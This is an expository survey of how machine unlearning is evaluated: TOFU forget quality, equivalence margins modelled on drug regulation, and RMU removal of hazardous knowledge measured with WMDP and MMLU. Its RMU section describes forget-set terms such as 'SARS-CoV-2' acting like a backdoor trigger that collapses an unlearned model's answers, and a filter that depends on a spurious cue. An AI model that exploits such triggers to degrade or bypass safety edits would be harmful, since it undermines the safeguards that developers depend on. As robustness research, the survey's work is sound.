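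Larger forget sets may be harder to unlearn, as researchers often say, but part of the difficulty comes from the test. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) steer a model's activations only on questions that resemble the forget set. Their smallest Llama model scores 0.77 with 40 questions and 0.0014 with 200, and they point out that the larger sample gives the test more power. Those p-values correspond to distances of 0.15 and 0.19.

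### An equivalence version

An equivalence test on the same data would need a margin for D, and the edited model would pass only if the upper confidence limit for D were below that margin. A single one-sided test is enough because D already includes gaps in both directions. At least two unlearning studies have run equivalence tests with declared margins, but TOFU has no such margin.

A simple upper limit follows from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds how far an observed distribution can stray from the true one. Applied to both models at 95 percent confidence overall, it gives

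upper limit = D + 2·√(ln 80 / 2n)

The second term is 0.47 with 40 questions, 0.21 with 200 and 0.15 with 400. So the model with D = 0.12 on 200 questions, which passes under the current rule, could have a true distance of 0.33. That is close to the 0.38 measured for a model that had unlearned nothing.

TOFU is also small for this purpose. On 400 questions, two models with identical distributions would typically show a distance of about 0.06 by chance, and adding 0.15 gives an upper limit of 0.21. With a margin of 0.10, a perfect edit would need about 1,700 questions for an even chance of passing. The bound is cautious, and a method that accounted for both models answering the same questions could give a tighter bound. But the bound also treats the questions as independent, although they come in groups of 20 about one author. The 1 percent set covers only two authors, which is too few to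 support much certainty about forgetting in general, whatever formula is used.

### Which answers the score looks at

Even a precise estimate of D would cover only the answers that the benchmark supplies. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, unlearned the 1 percent set from Llama 3.1 8B by gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the forget-set answers less probable. The logarithm of forget quality rose from −20.73 to −5.03. When they calculated it with the original answers instead of the paraphrases, it was −31.05. The edited model could still recite forgotten answers word for word, including one that said an invented Kuwaiti author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

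The example is less damning than it sounds, because this model would still have failed the benchmark's own threshold. Cho and colleagues use base-10 logarithms, so −5.03 is a p-value of about 0.00001. It would be a mistake to read the rise as progress toward forgetting. The figure of −31.05 is also puzzling, because an exact test with 40 questions per model cannot produce a p-value below about 10⁻²³. Their main point holds despite both objections, since the measured distance depends on which wording the tester chooses, and nothing in the benchmark justifies one wording over the others.

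Their alternative, called FADE, does without fixed answers. They sample 100 answers to each question from the reference model and measure how much less probable the edited model finds them. Then they do the same with the roles reversed and add the two averages:

FADE = average of log(P_ref / P_edited) over the reference's answers + average of log(P_edited / P_ref) over the edited model's answers

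The result is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. Cho and colleagues also computed it between reference models trained with different random seeds, which shows how low an unlearned model could reasonably get. None of the five unlearning methods they tested came near that level on any forget set. Two methods plateaued well above it, and gradient ascent and a close variant moved further from it as unlearning continued. One method had an almost ideal forget quality on the 10 percent set, but its sample output was the word "the" repeated over and over.

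When asked for the profession of another invented author's father, reference models with different seeds guess from much the same list: videographer, dermatologist, massage therapist. The unlearned models assign extremely low probability to all of these guesses. None of the five methods reproduced the behavior of a model that lacks the answer, which is to guess a plausible profession.

This matters for privacy, because odd behaviour on one person's name reveals that somebody asked for a deletion. A developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge may be content with a model that declines to answer, but that model would have a large FADE value even if it had kept none of the knowledge. FADE measures any difference from the behaviour of a model that lacks the knowledge, so a large value can mean retained knowledge, refusal or a broken model.

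### Two retrained models already differ

The seed comparison raises a problem for any margin. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) show how serious it can be in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, an auditing framework from researchers at Google and Cambridge. They trained an image classifier, chose ten training images to forget, and applied four simple unlearning methods. They also retrained the classifier from scratch without the ten images, once as the reference and twice with a harmless change, either a different batch size or half as many training steps. Neither of the two extra models was trained on the ten images, yet three of the four tests that looked for any difference at all rejected both every time.

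The framework allows a margin of tolerated difference, ε. Its hockey-stick divergence is zero as long as no set of outputs is more than e^ε times as probable under one model as under the other. At ε = 0.1, which allows a factor of about 1.1, the test still rejected the model with half the training steps every time and the one with the different batch size 40 percent of the time. It rejected a model "unlearned" by pruning only 10 percent of the time. A margin narrower than the variation between retrained models rejects good models for reasons unrelated to forgetting. In *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, a later account for general readers, Ribero (2026) adds that unlearning methods which don't retrace the original training can never match a retrained model exactly, so they cannot meet a margin of zero.

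Ribero and colleagues instead propose a relative test of whether the edited model is closer to the retrained model or to the original. Both retrained models passed every time. Of the four unlearning methods, the one that trains on random labels passed and the other three always failed. The researchers used simplified versions of the methods and did not mean to rank them.

This solves the false-alarm problem but supports a much weaker claim. A model that has moved slightly more than halfway from the original to the reference would pass, even though the knowledge it was meant to forget would be far from gone. Both tests also follow TOFU in taking successful unlearning as the null hypothesis, so a test with a small enough sample will rarely reject it, even if the unlearning failed.

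For TOFU, a developer can feasibly address this by training several reference models with different seeds, measuring D between them, and setting the margin above that range before testing the edited model. Maini and colleagues compared two reference models on 200 questions that neither had seen and got a p-value of 0.87, which corresponds to a D of about 0.06. But those models differed in how many authors they had trained on, and one pair gives little information about the spread across seeds. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) argues that "the model trained without" some data does not identify a single model unless the order of the examples, the random seeds and the other details of the run are also fixed.

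### Model utility

TOFU measures retained abilities with one number, called model utility. It uses questions about the invented authors the model should still remember, real authors, and world facts. Each of these three groups gets three scores between 0 and 1: the probability of the right answer, ROUGE, and one minus the truth ratio (or zero if that is negative). Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine scores, which is nine divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Maini and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that a very low score on any one measure would be visible in the result. If one score is close to zero, so is the harmonic mean, while an ordinary average would fall by at most one ninth, or about 0.11.

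A large drop in one of the nine numbers can still be hidden in the combined score if that number stays well above zero. Hossain and Kagal report all nine for the reference model and for a model unlearned with gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

| | Reference | Gradient difference |
|---|---|---|
| Authors to keep: ROUGE | 0.976 | 0.466 |
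| Authors to keep: probability | 0.989 | 0.548 |
| Real authors: probability | 0.434 | 0.564 |
| World facts: probability | 0.414 | 0.465 |
| Model utility (all nine measures) | 0.614 | 0.589 |

The unlearned model reproduces less than half as much of the answers it was supposed to keep, but model utility falls by only 0.025. The drop is small because model utility is a harmonic mean, which depends most on the smallest numbers, and some of those went up. A developer who declared a margin of 0.03 for model utility would have called this model intact. The margin has to apply to each group separately, or at least to the authors closest to the forget set.

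### The score as a ranking tool

Forget quality is easier to defend when it isn't used as a pass mark. All methods tested on one forget set are scored on the same number of questions, so the p-value always falls as D rises, and ranking methods by p gives the same order as ranking them by D. A very low score is also sound evidence of a difference from the reference model, and none of the methods in the original paper reached 0.05 on the 1 percent set. Models that overshoot also score low, because they too differ from the reference. In Hossain and Kagal's tests, gradient ascent made the forgotten answers practically impossible and scored about 10⁻²².

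The truth ratio itself has performed well. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) built 30 models that had trained on the forgotten facts in various forms and 30 that had not. The truth ratio correctly ranked a random pair, one from each group, 95 percent of the time, the best result among 12 measures. The truth ratio did much worse when they retrained unlearned models on the forget set, because many of these models regained the facts faster than a reference model learned them.

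Contrary to *K-Bench* (2026), a model that merely refuses to answer doesn't generally get a high forget quality, because the truth ratio uses the probabilities of given answers, not the text the model writes. When Turani and colleagues added an instruction to refuse, the scores stayed at 0.003 on the 1 percent set and 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ on the 5 percent set. A better reason for concern is that a broken model producing gibberish can score well. Maini and colleagues concede this and rely on model utility to detect such models.

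The ranking stops being informative near the top. Turani and colleagues report scores of 0.77 for their small model and 0.92 for a larger one on the 1 percent set. With 40 questions, those scores correspond to distances of 6/40 and 5/40, a difference of one question.

Current practice is split. The original TOFU code now directs users to OpenUnlearning, which keeps forget quality as one of several privacy measures but ranks methods by combined scores for memorization, privacy and utility. *TULIP* (September 2026) still reports the p-value and treats a higher one as closer to the reference. *UnlearningSoup* (September 2026) uses a harmonic mean of four OpenUnlearning measures, where higher means more forgetting. This avoids the p-value, but a higher score may not mean that the model is closer to the reference. On a similar scale in Dorna and colleagues' results, the reference model, which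 was never trained on the facts to be forgotten, scores 0.31, while gradient difference scores 0.97. A developer who maximised this score would therefore choose a model that overshoots the reference.

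## Two unlearning studies that declared a margin

Before running an equivalence test on an unlearned model, researchers must decide how large a difference to tolerate. The result depends on this margin as much as on the data. Drug regulators have written at length about how to choose a margin, and two unlearning studies from summer 2026 each chose one for quite different reasons.

### How drug regulators set a margin

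FDA's procedure, summarized in *Estimands and the Choice of Non-Inferiority Margin under ICH E9(R1)* (Mütze, Lynggaard and colleagues, 2026), has a statistical step and a clinical step. In the statistical step, researchers pool the old trials that compared the established drug with a placebo and estimate the drug's whole effect, M1. In the clinical step, they decide how much of that effect patients could acceptably lose. This amount, M2, becomes the margin for the new trial. M1 is only an upper limit for the margin, because a drug that barely beats a placebo is not an acceptable replacement for one that works well.

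In an example from EMA, the 95 percent confidence interval for the established drug's advantage over placebo runs from 10 to 16 points. M1 is the lower end, 10, because the old trials are consistent with a true advantage that small. If the constancy assumption holds, a new drug that passes with a margin of 4 preserves at least (10 − 4)/10, or 60 percent, of the advantage. Keeping the margin well below M1 leaves some room in case the assumption fails.

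A new drug that preserves 60 percent of the established drug's effect is better than a placebo, but losing the other 40 percent could still matter to patients, especially if the established drug's effect is very large. EMA therefore does not accept a fraction of the effect as a clinical justification unless the researchers also consider what the loss would mean for patients. It wants them to cite trials in which a difference of a given size turned out not to matter, and recommends consulting specialists or patient representatives.

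EMA also warns against choosing a margin because it is easy to meet. If a trial of feasible size can't rule out a serious loss, the researchers should say so instead of defining "an arbitrary achievable margin". They also may not widen the margin because they expect the new drug to have other advantages, such as fewer side effects. They have to demonstrate those advantages and weigh them separately. Likewise, removing dangerous knowledge may well be worth losing a few points of general ability, which could justify releasing a slightly damaged model but not calling it intact.

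Setting M2 still requires judgment. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that drug companies complained that FDA's 2010 draft defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively". The final version gave no new definition.

If a model scores 58 percent on a four-choice test, where guessing scores 25 percent, M1 is 33 points. (If the test has 1,000 questions, the lower end of the confidence interval is about 55 percent, so a strict calculation gives 30.) The "keep half" rule from the reteplase trial would permit a loss of 16.5 points, down to 41.5 percent, and few people would call that model intact. A margin of 2 points would preserve 94 percent of those 33 points.

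M1 is therefore most useful on tests that the original model barely passes, where even a margin of 2 or 3 points may be too wide. On tests where the model does well, the developer needs something like a clinical justification for the margin, based on how people use the model. For example, if a smaller, cheaper model scores 55 percent on the same test, 3 points below the original, an edit that lowers the original's score by 3 points removes its whole advantage on that test. The developer could then defend a margin of 1 point more easily than one of 3.

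M1 also depends on the estimand, the exact quantity that the study measures. Mütze and colleagues simulated 150,000 patients on a weight-loss drug and 150,000 on a placebo. Some patients had an event, such as starting another treatment, after which their average weight followed that of the placebo group. The more common these events were, the smaller the drug's measured advantage. Unreadable answers can have a similar effect on a benchmark. If a tenth of a model's answers are unreadable and count as wrong, the model might score 58 percent. Leaving them out would raise the score to 64 percent and M1 from 33 points to 39, so a margin justified for one way of scoring may not suit the other.

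### A margin of 0.1 for similarity to books

In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) tested whether unlearning stops a model from imitating books. They translated passages from pre-1900 Dutch literary works into English and modern Dutch, and wrote a request to go with each passage. For each language, they fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on about 500 of these pairs. They then used negative preference optimization to make each model unlearn about 130 of the pairs. This method makes the answers in those pairs less probable, while a second term keeps the model close to its earlier behavior on the other 350 or so.

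Scharrenberg and Sun compared the model's outputs with the original passages on nine measures, each scored from 0 to 1. Exact match, BLEU and ROUGE measure shared wording. For the other six, a second language model rated the texts' similarity in features such as plot or narrative voice, using five categories scored 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The authors set the margin at ±0.1, which they describe as roughly half a category and the smallest difference that matters in practice.

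This is an attempt at a clinical justification, because it refers to what the scores mean, but it is a weak one. Neighboring verdicts are 0.2 or 0.3 apart, and Scharrenberg and Sun call this spacing heuristic and say they have not calibrated it. They also have no judgments from legal experts to show that half a category is immaterial. Exact match has no categories, and a loss of 0.1 means the model no longer reproduces one passage in ten word for word.

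On the retain set, the unlearned model did not meet the margin on any of the nine measures in either language. The p-values for equivalence ranged from 0.30 to 0.99. Here are six of the eighteen results, with a column for the opposite test (whether the loss is greater than 0.1).

| Measure, on passages to be kept | Before | After | p for equivalence | p for a loss above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
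| Exact match, English | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| BLEU, English | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Plot structure, English | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Character, English | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Narrative voice, Dutch | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| World-building, English | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Scharrenberg and Sun write that "equivalence is rejected" when the p-value is above 0.05. An equivalence test cannot reject equivalence, because a high p-value means only that the data did not rule out a difference of 0.1 or more. This mistake is the reverse of taking a non-significant difference as proof of equivalence.

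Showing that the loss exceeds 0.1 requires a test in the opposite direction, whose p-value is one minus the reported value. Only three of the eighteen p-values are then below 0.05: those for exact match in both languages and BLEU in English. None of the three would remain significant after a standard correction for running eighteen tests. The other fifteen results are inconclusive, and for English world-building and Dutch narrative voice the measured loss was smaller than the margin.

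The developer has the burden of showing that the loss is small, and did not meet it on any measure. A fall in exact match from 1.00 to 0.55 is heavy damage if the model was supposed to keep those passages. But failing to show that a loss is small is not the same as showing that it is large, and a developer deciding whether to collect more data needs to know which result they have.

More data might have settled most of the results. The retain set contains about 350 passages, but the p-values seem to come from about 20. If exact match had fallen from 1.00 to 0.55 on 350 passages, the standard error would have been about 0.03, and the p-value would have been 1 to many decimal places. The exact-match averages in the two languages (1.00, 0.55, 0.95 and 0.45) are also all multiples of 0.05, which fits a sample of 20. If the sample was 20, the same averages and spread on all 350 passages would have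 established equivalence for English world-building and Dutch narrative voice, and shown a loss greater than the margin on most of the other measures.

Scharrenberg and Sun say the test compared the unlearned model with the baseline, the Llama model before fine-tuning, to see whether unlearning had undone the effect of the books. The figures they print, however, compare the unlearned model with the fine-tuned one. That is the right comparison for retained abilities, but it can't support their conclusion that the unlearned model is still closer to the books than the baseline is.

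On the forget set, writing style and narrative voice scored roughly 0.25 to 0.35 after unlearning, while the baseline averaged 0.18 across the two in English and 0.08 in Dutch. The gap may reflect both residual ability and a difference in prompts. The baseline was given general themes, whereas the other models were given the training requests, which mention characters, settings or events from the books. Such details would probably lead even a model not trained on a book to write something closer to it. Running the baseline on the same requests would show how much of the gap remains.

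### A margin based on noise

A month later, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* that equivalence testing appeared to be new to unlearning research. They set a margin of ±5 percentage points and used it to compare several ways of unlearning with one another, to find out whether it matters which weights a method may change. They did not use it to compare an edited model with the original.

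Their models were image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. To unlearn a class such as cats, they trained the classifier to give cat pictures random wrong labels and pictures from the other classes their correct labels. The well-known method SalUn trains only the weights that seem most relevant to the class, here half of them. Habbati and colleagues also tried training a random half of the weights, and training all of them. They unlearned ten classes from each collection, one at a time, and repeated every run with three random seeds. They averaged over the seeds, so each comparison used ten pairs of numbers, one pair per class.

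With all three methods, the classifier stopped naming the forgotten class. Habbati and colleagues then measured how much of the class was still recognizable in the activations. Their main measure was prototype recovery. They averaged the activations for five pictures of the class and counted how many other pictures of that class they could identify with the average. On CIFAR-10, recovery was 93.2 percent with SalUn's selection, 93.9 percent with a random half of the weights and 93.6 percent with all of them. In all three pairwise comparisons, the methods were equivalent within 5 points, with p below 0.001. On CIFAR-100, recovery averaged 25.5, 26.7 and 27.4 percent, but results varied so much between classes that the p-values ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. Habbati and colleagues correctly call these comparisons inconclusive and estimate that a conclusive test would have needed about 40 classes.

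They chose a margin of 5 points because recovery on CIFAR-10 varied by about 3 to 4 points between seeds, and they argue that a smaller difference could not be distinguished from noise. They also say that a difference below 5 points would not be meaningful to an attacker, but give no argument for this.

Seed noise is a reasonable lower limit for a margin in some comparisons. Even a perfect edit can fail a test whose margin is narrower than the noise, as the retrained classifiers of Ribero and colleagues showed. A developer who releases the result of a single training run also accepts whatever that seed produced.

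Random variation between seeds does not make a loss acceptable. It can raise or lower a score, whereas a loss caused by an edit only lowers it, and three successive edits that each lower it by 3 points lower it by 9 in total. Averaging also reduces the noise. Individual results may vary by 3 or 4 points, but the average over ten CIFAR-10 classes varied by only 0.3 to 0.8 points between seeds for these three methods, so the study could detect differences far smaller than 5 points. On CIFAR-100 the same average varied by 4 to 5 points, so the same rule would have allowed a wider margin because the measurement was less precise. That is close to the achievable margin that EMA warns against.

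Comparing the margin with M1 reveals a more serious problem. The established treatment here is SalUn, and the untreated case is the original model.

| Prototype recovery of the forgotten class | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.3% | 67.9% |
| After SalUn | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Effect of SalUn (M1) | 1.1 points | 42.4 points |
| Result with a 5-point margin | Equivalent | Inconclusive |

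On CIFAR-10, SalUn lowered recovery by only 1.1 points, so the 5-point margin is more than four times M1. Even the original model, which has unlearned nothing, is within 5 points of the unlearned one. The three methods are equivalent on this measure because none of them removed much. The result can't show whether the choice of weights would matter in a method that does remove the class from the activations. Habbati and colleagues included the retrained model and point out that all three methods leave recovery about 52 points above that model's.

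On CIFAR-100, SalUn had a large effect on prototype recovery, and the test could detect a bad choice of weights. When Habbati and colleagues froze the last part of the network and changed only the earlier layers, recovery was 59.0 percent, more than 33 points higher than with SalUn. But the three main comparisons were inconclusive on this dataset.

They rely instead on a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognize the classes from the activations. On CIFAR-100 it recognized 92.5 percent of the forgotten class's pictures after SalUn and 87.4 percent in a model retrained without that class. This gap of 5.1 points is barely larger than the margin, so a method could move most of the way from SalUn to exact retraining and still count as equivalent to SalUn. But the measured differences between the three methods were at most 0.6 points. With ten pairs and a p-value below 0.001, these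 results support a margin of about 2.5 points, so the conclusion holds under a stricter standard than the one Habbati and colleagues declared.

### Margins read off the data

A researcher can also report the smallest margin that the results would have met, instead of fixing one. Ferrara (2026) does this in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, a study of whether language models can detect changes to their activations. Ferrara altered the activations in some runs but not others, and asked the model each time whether anything had changed. The score was AUROC, the probability that an altered run gets a higher "something changed" rating than an unaltered one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5.

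Over 11,216 paired trials, the models scored about 0.5007. Ferrara then calculated the smallest margin at which an equivalence test would succeed, which is the measured advantage over guessing plus a multiple of its standard error. This margin was below 0.15 percentage points. The test could detect the ability, because a model Ferrara had fine-tuned to report such changes classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs correctly.

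Ferrara works this way so that the researcher doesn't choose the margin. EMA is wary of the practice and wants conclusions to be based on the margin fixed in advance, not on the observed confidence interval, because reading off the interval amounts to repeating the test with smaller and smaller margins until it fails. Such repeated testing can raise the rate of false conclusions if researchers go on to test secondary outcomes under the same plan.

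The repetition does no harm for a single measure, because the smallest margin is a confidence limit, and a 95 percent limit is too low in 5 percent of studies, whatever its value. Ferrara's bound is sound as a measurement, but it doesn't establish how small is small enough. Nobody is likely to dispute that 0.15 points is negligible. If the bound had been 3 points, though, a developer could have chosen 3 points as the margin after seeing the result.

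The CIFAR-100 results show how tempting it is to choose a margin after seeing the data. The published differences and p-values imply that the three inconclusive comparisons of prototype recovery would have met margins of roughly 6 to 9 points. A margin of 10 points would therefore have turned all three into successes, while preserving about three quarters of SalUn's 42-point effect. That margin might have been defensible if Habbati and colleagues had declared it beforehand and given a reason for it, but anyone who proposes it now already knows that all three comparisons would pass.

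The smallest supported margin is worth reporting beside a verdict, because readers may disagree with the margin a study chose. In the copyright study, which used a margin of 0.1, English world-building and English exact match both get a "No" for equivalence, even though world-building would have met a margin of about 0.14 and exact match showed a measured loss of 0.45.

A bound also applies only to the quantity measured. One of Ferrara's models gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial that could be scored, so the AUROC for its answers was exactly 0.5. But the model's confidence in its answer distinguished altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647. Similarly, a tight bound on an unlearned model's accuracy applies only to its accuracy.

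A benchmark can be too small to test any margin worth declaring. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compared three pairs of settings for measuring a model's confidence on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The margin, registered in advance, was 0.015. The audit reports all three comparisons as inconclusive and keeps the original margin, as EMA would advise. In one of them, which changed the temperature (a setting for how random the model's choices are), the confidence interval excluded zero, so there was a difference, but it could have been smaller or larger than the margin. Accuracy on the same questions would be little easier to certify, since by the sample-size formula for compressed models,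 198 questions are enough for a 2-point margin only if churn is below about 1.3 percent.

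## Unlearning hazardous knowledge with RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for dangerous knowledge in language models and a method of removing it. This is the best-known attempt to remove such knowledge, and it also involves tests too small for a useful margin.

### The benchmark and the method

The ICML 2024 version of *The WMDP Benchmark* tests for hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Questions about building a weapon would help attackers, so experts wrote questions about precursors, components and neighboring topics instead. A model that cannot answer these questions probably lacks the more dangerous knowledge too.

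The method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Its forget set contains biology papers and passages about hacking from GitHub, and its retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Before training, the developer draws a random direction u, which then stays fixed. Training minimizes a sum of two penalties on the activations at one layer:

forget loss = average over hazardous text of ‖new activation − c·u‖²

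retain loss = average over ordinary text of ‖new activation − original activation‖²

total loss = forget loss + α · retain loss

The double bars stand for the length of the difference between two activations. The number c sets how far along u the target lies, and α sets the weight of the retain loss.

On text about anthrax, the forget loss pulls the activation for every token toward the same point, c·u, regardless of the passage. The later layers then receive little information about the text. Dang, Pham and colleagues showed mathematically that this lowers the model's confidence in each token, so that it writes wrong or nonsensical answers. On text about bridges, the retain loss keeps the activations where they were. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, which are layers 5 to 7 of 32 in the seven-billion-parameter model Zephyr.

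Neither penalty protects harmless knowledge of virology. Li and colleagues had collected ordinary biology and computing texts for the retain set, but they used Wikitext because RMU worked better when the retain and forget sets had clearly different content. When the content was similar, the model tended to relearn what it was supposed to forget. RMU's effect on a textbook fact about viruses therefore depends on whether the model processes it more like a hazardous paper or a Wikipedia article.

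| Percent correct, before → after RMU | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) uses 25 percent, the score expected from guessing, as the target for WMDP. Zephyr's 31.2 percent is close to that, but on 1,273 biology questions it is still clearly above guessing. This score doesn't measure whether further training can restore the knowledge.

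RMU appears to preserve the models' other abilities in this table. *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's web page for an earlier version of the method, says that version left MMLU accuracy "nearly untouched". Zephyr's 1-point loss on MMLU would pass a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin even if churn were 25 percent. Yi-34B would fail because its measured loss is already 2 points.

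### Large losses inside a small average

Li and colleagues also looked at the four MMLU subjects closest to the hazards, and Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) reprint the scores for Zephyr in *Position*. The last two columns below are calculated from those scores and the number of questions in each subject, assuming the overall score counts every question equally.

| MMLU subject | Questions | Before | After | Net answers lost | Share of the score above guessing lost |
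|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 144 | 68.1% | 63.2% | 7 | 11% |
| Virology | 166 | 52.4% | 25.9% | 44 | 97% |
| College computer science | 100 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1 | 4% |
| Computer security | 100 | 65.0% | 45.0% | 20 | 50% |
| The other 53 subjects | 13,532 | 58.1% | 57.6% | about 70 | about 2% |
| All of MMLU | 14,042 | 58.1% | 57.1% | about 140 | 3% |

RMU removed nearly all of Zephyr's measurable knowledge of virology and half of its measurable knowledge of computer security. The four subjects make up less than 4 percent of MMLU but account for about half of the net loss.

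Each subject is such a small part of the MMLU average that a large loss in one barely changes it. A fall in virology from 52.4 percent to guessing lowers the overall score by only 0.32 points. A true loss of 2 points on MMLU could mean that seven subjects of 100 questions each fell from 65 percent to guessing while the other fifty did not change.

The earlier version of the method, called CUT, did more damage to Yi-34B. The model's score fell from 72.9 to 69.0 percent on MMLU, from 84 to 46 on computer security, and from 67 to 52 on college computer science.

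### What 100 questions can certify

A developer could respond by setting a margin for each subject. The sample-size formula for compressed models, solved for the margin, shows how tight that margin can be. For an 80 percent chance of passing an undamaged model with a 90 percent interval, the margin must be at least

margin = 2.4865 × √(churn / n)

With 100 questions and churn of 0.14, the margin is 9.3 points, or 10.5 with the stricter 95 percent interval. The margin could be 7.2 points for virology, which has 166 questions, and 7.8 for college biology. If a developer required a pass in all four subjects, an undamaged model with an 80 percent chance of passing each one would pass all four only about 41 percent of the time.

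These tests are small, but they can still detect large losses. The 95 percent interval for the loss is 16 to 37 points in virology and 6 to 34 in computer security, so chance does not explain either loss. These intervals treat the two sets of answers as independent, which usually exaggerates the uncertainty.

Li and colleagues' claim that RMU retains performance in college biology and college computer science is less certain. At 14 percent churn, the interval for college biology runs from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 11, and the one for college computer science from a gain of 6 to a loss of 8. RMU may have preserved performance in both subjects, but neither result rules out a loss that a biology student or a programmer would notice. Unlearning may also cause more churn than compression does, which would widen both intervals.

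### Would the retain test have shown the damage?

Assay sensitivity requires evidence that a test would have detected damage if there had been any. Li and colleagues' results show that MMLU can detect broad damage. Two of the other unlearning methods they tried on Zephyr, SSD and LLMU, lowered its MMLU score to 40.7 and 44.7 percent, respectively.

MMLU is not very sensitive to some other kinds of damage. Another unlearning method, SCRUB, lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by 7 points, to 51.2 percent. But it also lowered the model's score from 7.33 to 1.43 on MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations on a scale from 1 to 10. The edited model could still answer multiple-choice questions correctly fairly often, but it could barely hold a conversation. Li and colleagues were right to report both tests. RMU did well on MT-Bench, lowering Zephyr's score by only 0.23.

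The overall MMLU score fails as a retain test when the damage is confined to a small subject. Wiping out a model's knowledge of virology would lower the score by about 0.32 points. If 14 percent of answers switch between right and wrong after unlearning, the standard error of the measured loss is also about 0.32 points, so a developer who saw only the overall score could not have told whether the model had lost virology.

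A subject score can also be insensitive if the original model was weak in that subject. Li and colleagues used RMU to remove three other parts of MMLU from Zephyr and tested a related subject each time.

| Removed | Related subject to keep | Before | After | Share of the score above guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Jurisprudence | 71.3% | 37.0% | 74% |
| Physics | College and high school mathematics | 34.6% | 29.2% | 56% |
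| Economics | Econometrics | 45.6% | 41.2% | 21% |

Zephyr lost 5.4 points in mathematics and 34 in jurisprudence. It had started only 9.6 points above guessing in mathematics, so it lost more than half of its measurable ability there. A test that allowed a 10-point loss would have passed a model that was only guessing in mathematics. The econometrics score changed by only five answers out of 114, which is too few to support a conclusion either way.

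### Ordinary questions that mention the hazard

All of these tests ask harmless questions in harmless contexts. Thaker and colleagues changed the context by replacing one randomly chosen wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in RMU's forget set. They left out questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", where the new option might have been correct. The right answer was still available, and the questions were, if anything, easier, because one of the wrong options was now absurd.

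The original Zephyr generally scored higher on the altered questions. The RMU version lost about 28 points across MMLU and nearly 30 in college biology, which left it close to chance. A variant called RMU-LAT, which adds adversarial training to make the removal harder to undo, scored below chance in every reported category.

This is much stronger evidence of damage than the subject scores. The original model answered the same altered questions, so the change in wording can't explain the fall. The test is also large, and the roughly 13,800 questions left after 265 dropped out could support a margin of 0.8 points at 14 percent churn. But it measures something different from the virology test. It shows that a forgotten term can disrupt abilities the model still has, not which facts about viruses the model has lost.

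*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) suggests that RMU training ties words from the forget set to the random target, which fits how the method works. Such a word in a harmless question then acts like a backdoor trigger and pushes the activations toward that target. To counter this, the paper proposes adding small random noise to the activations that the model has to match on ordinary text, which teaches the model to tolerate some disturbance.

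Other unlearning methods have this problem too. Thaker and colleagues also paired two questions from TOFU, one about an author the model should have forgotten and one about an author it should remember. A model retrained without the first author invents an answer to the first question and gets the second one right. A model unlearned by preference optimization, which trains it to prefer refusing, declined to answer either. A model unlearned with ECO answered both correctly, revealing what it should have forgotten. Gradient ascent's scores were more stable but started lower. *BLUR* (2025) is a benchmark made of such combined questions.

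ECO also shows that a method can pass both halves of a test without separating hazardous from harmless knowledge. It uses a classifier to spot hazardous questions and scrambles the model's input when it finds one. In the first version of ECO, the classifier had learned to rely on the sentence that the testing program puts before each question. That sentence names the subject, and the MMLU subject names generally included "college", while the WMDP names did not. When Thaker and colleagues removed the sentence, the classifier was right 37 percent of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

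### Over-unlearning

Researchers call damage to retained material close to the forget set over-unlearning. Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly tried to measure it directly.

In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, presented at ICML 2026, Ha, Park and Yoon (2025) studied image classifiers. They ranked the retained images by how closely the original model's activations on them resembled its activations on the forgotten class. Many unlearning methods kept high accuracy across all retained images but lost more accuracy on the 2, 5 and 10 percent closest to the forgotten class.

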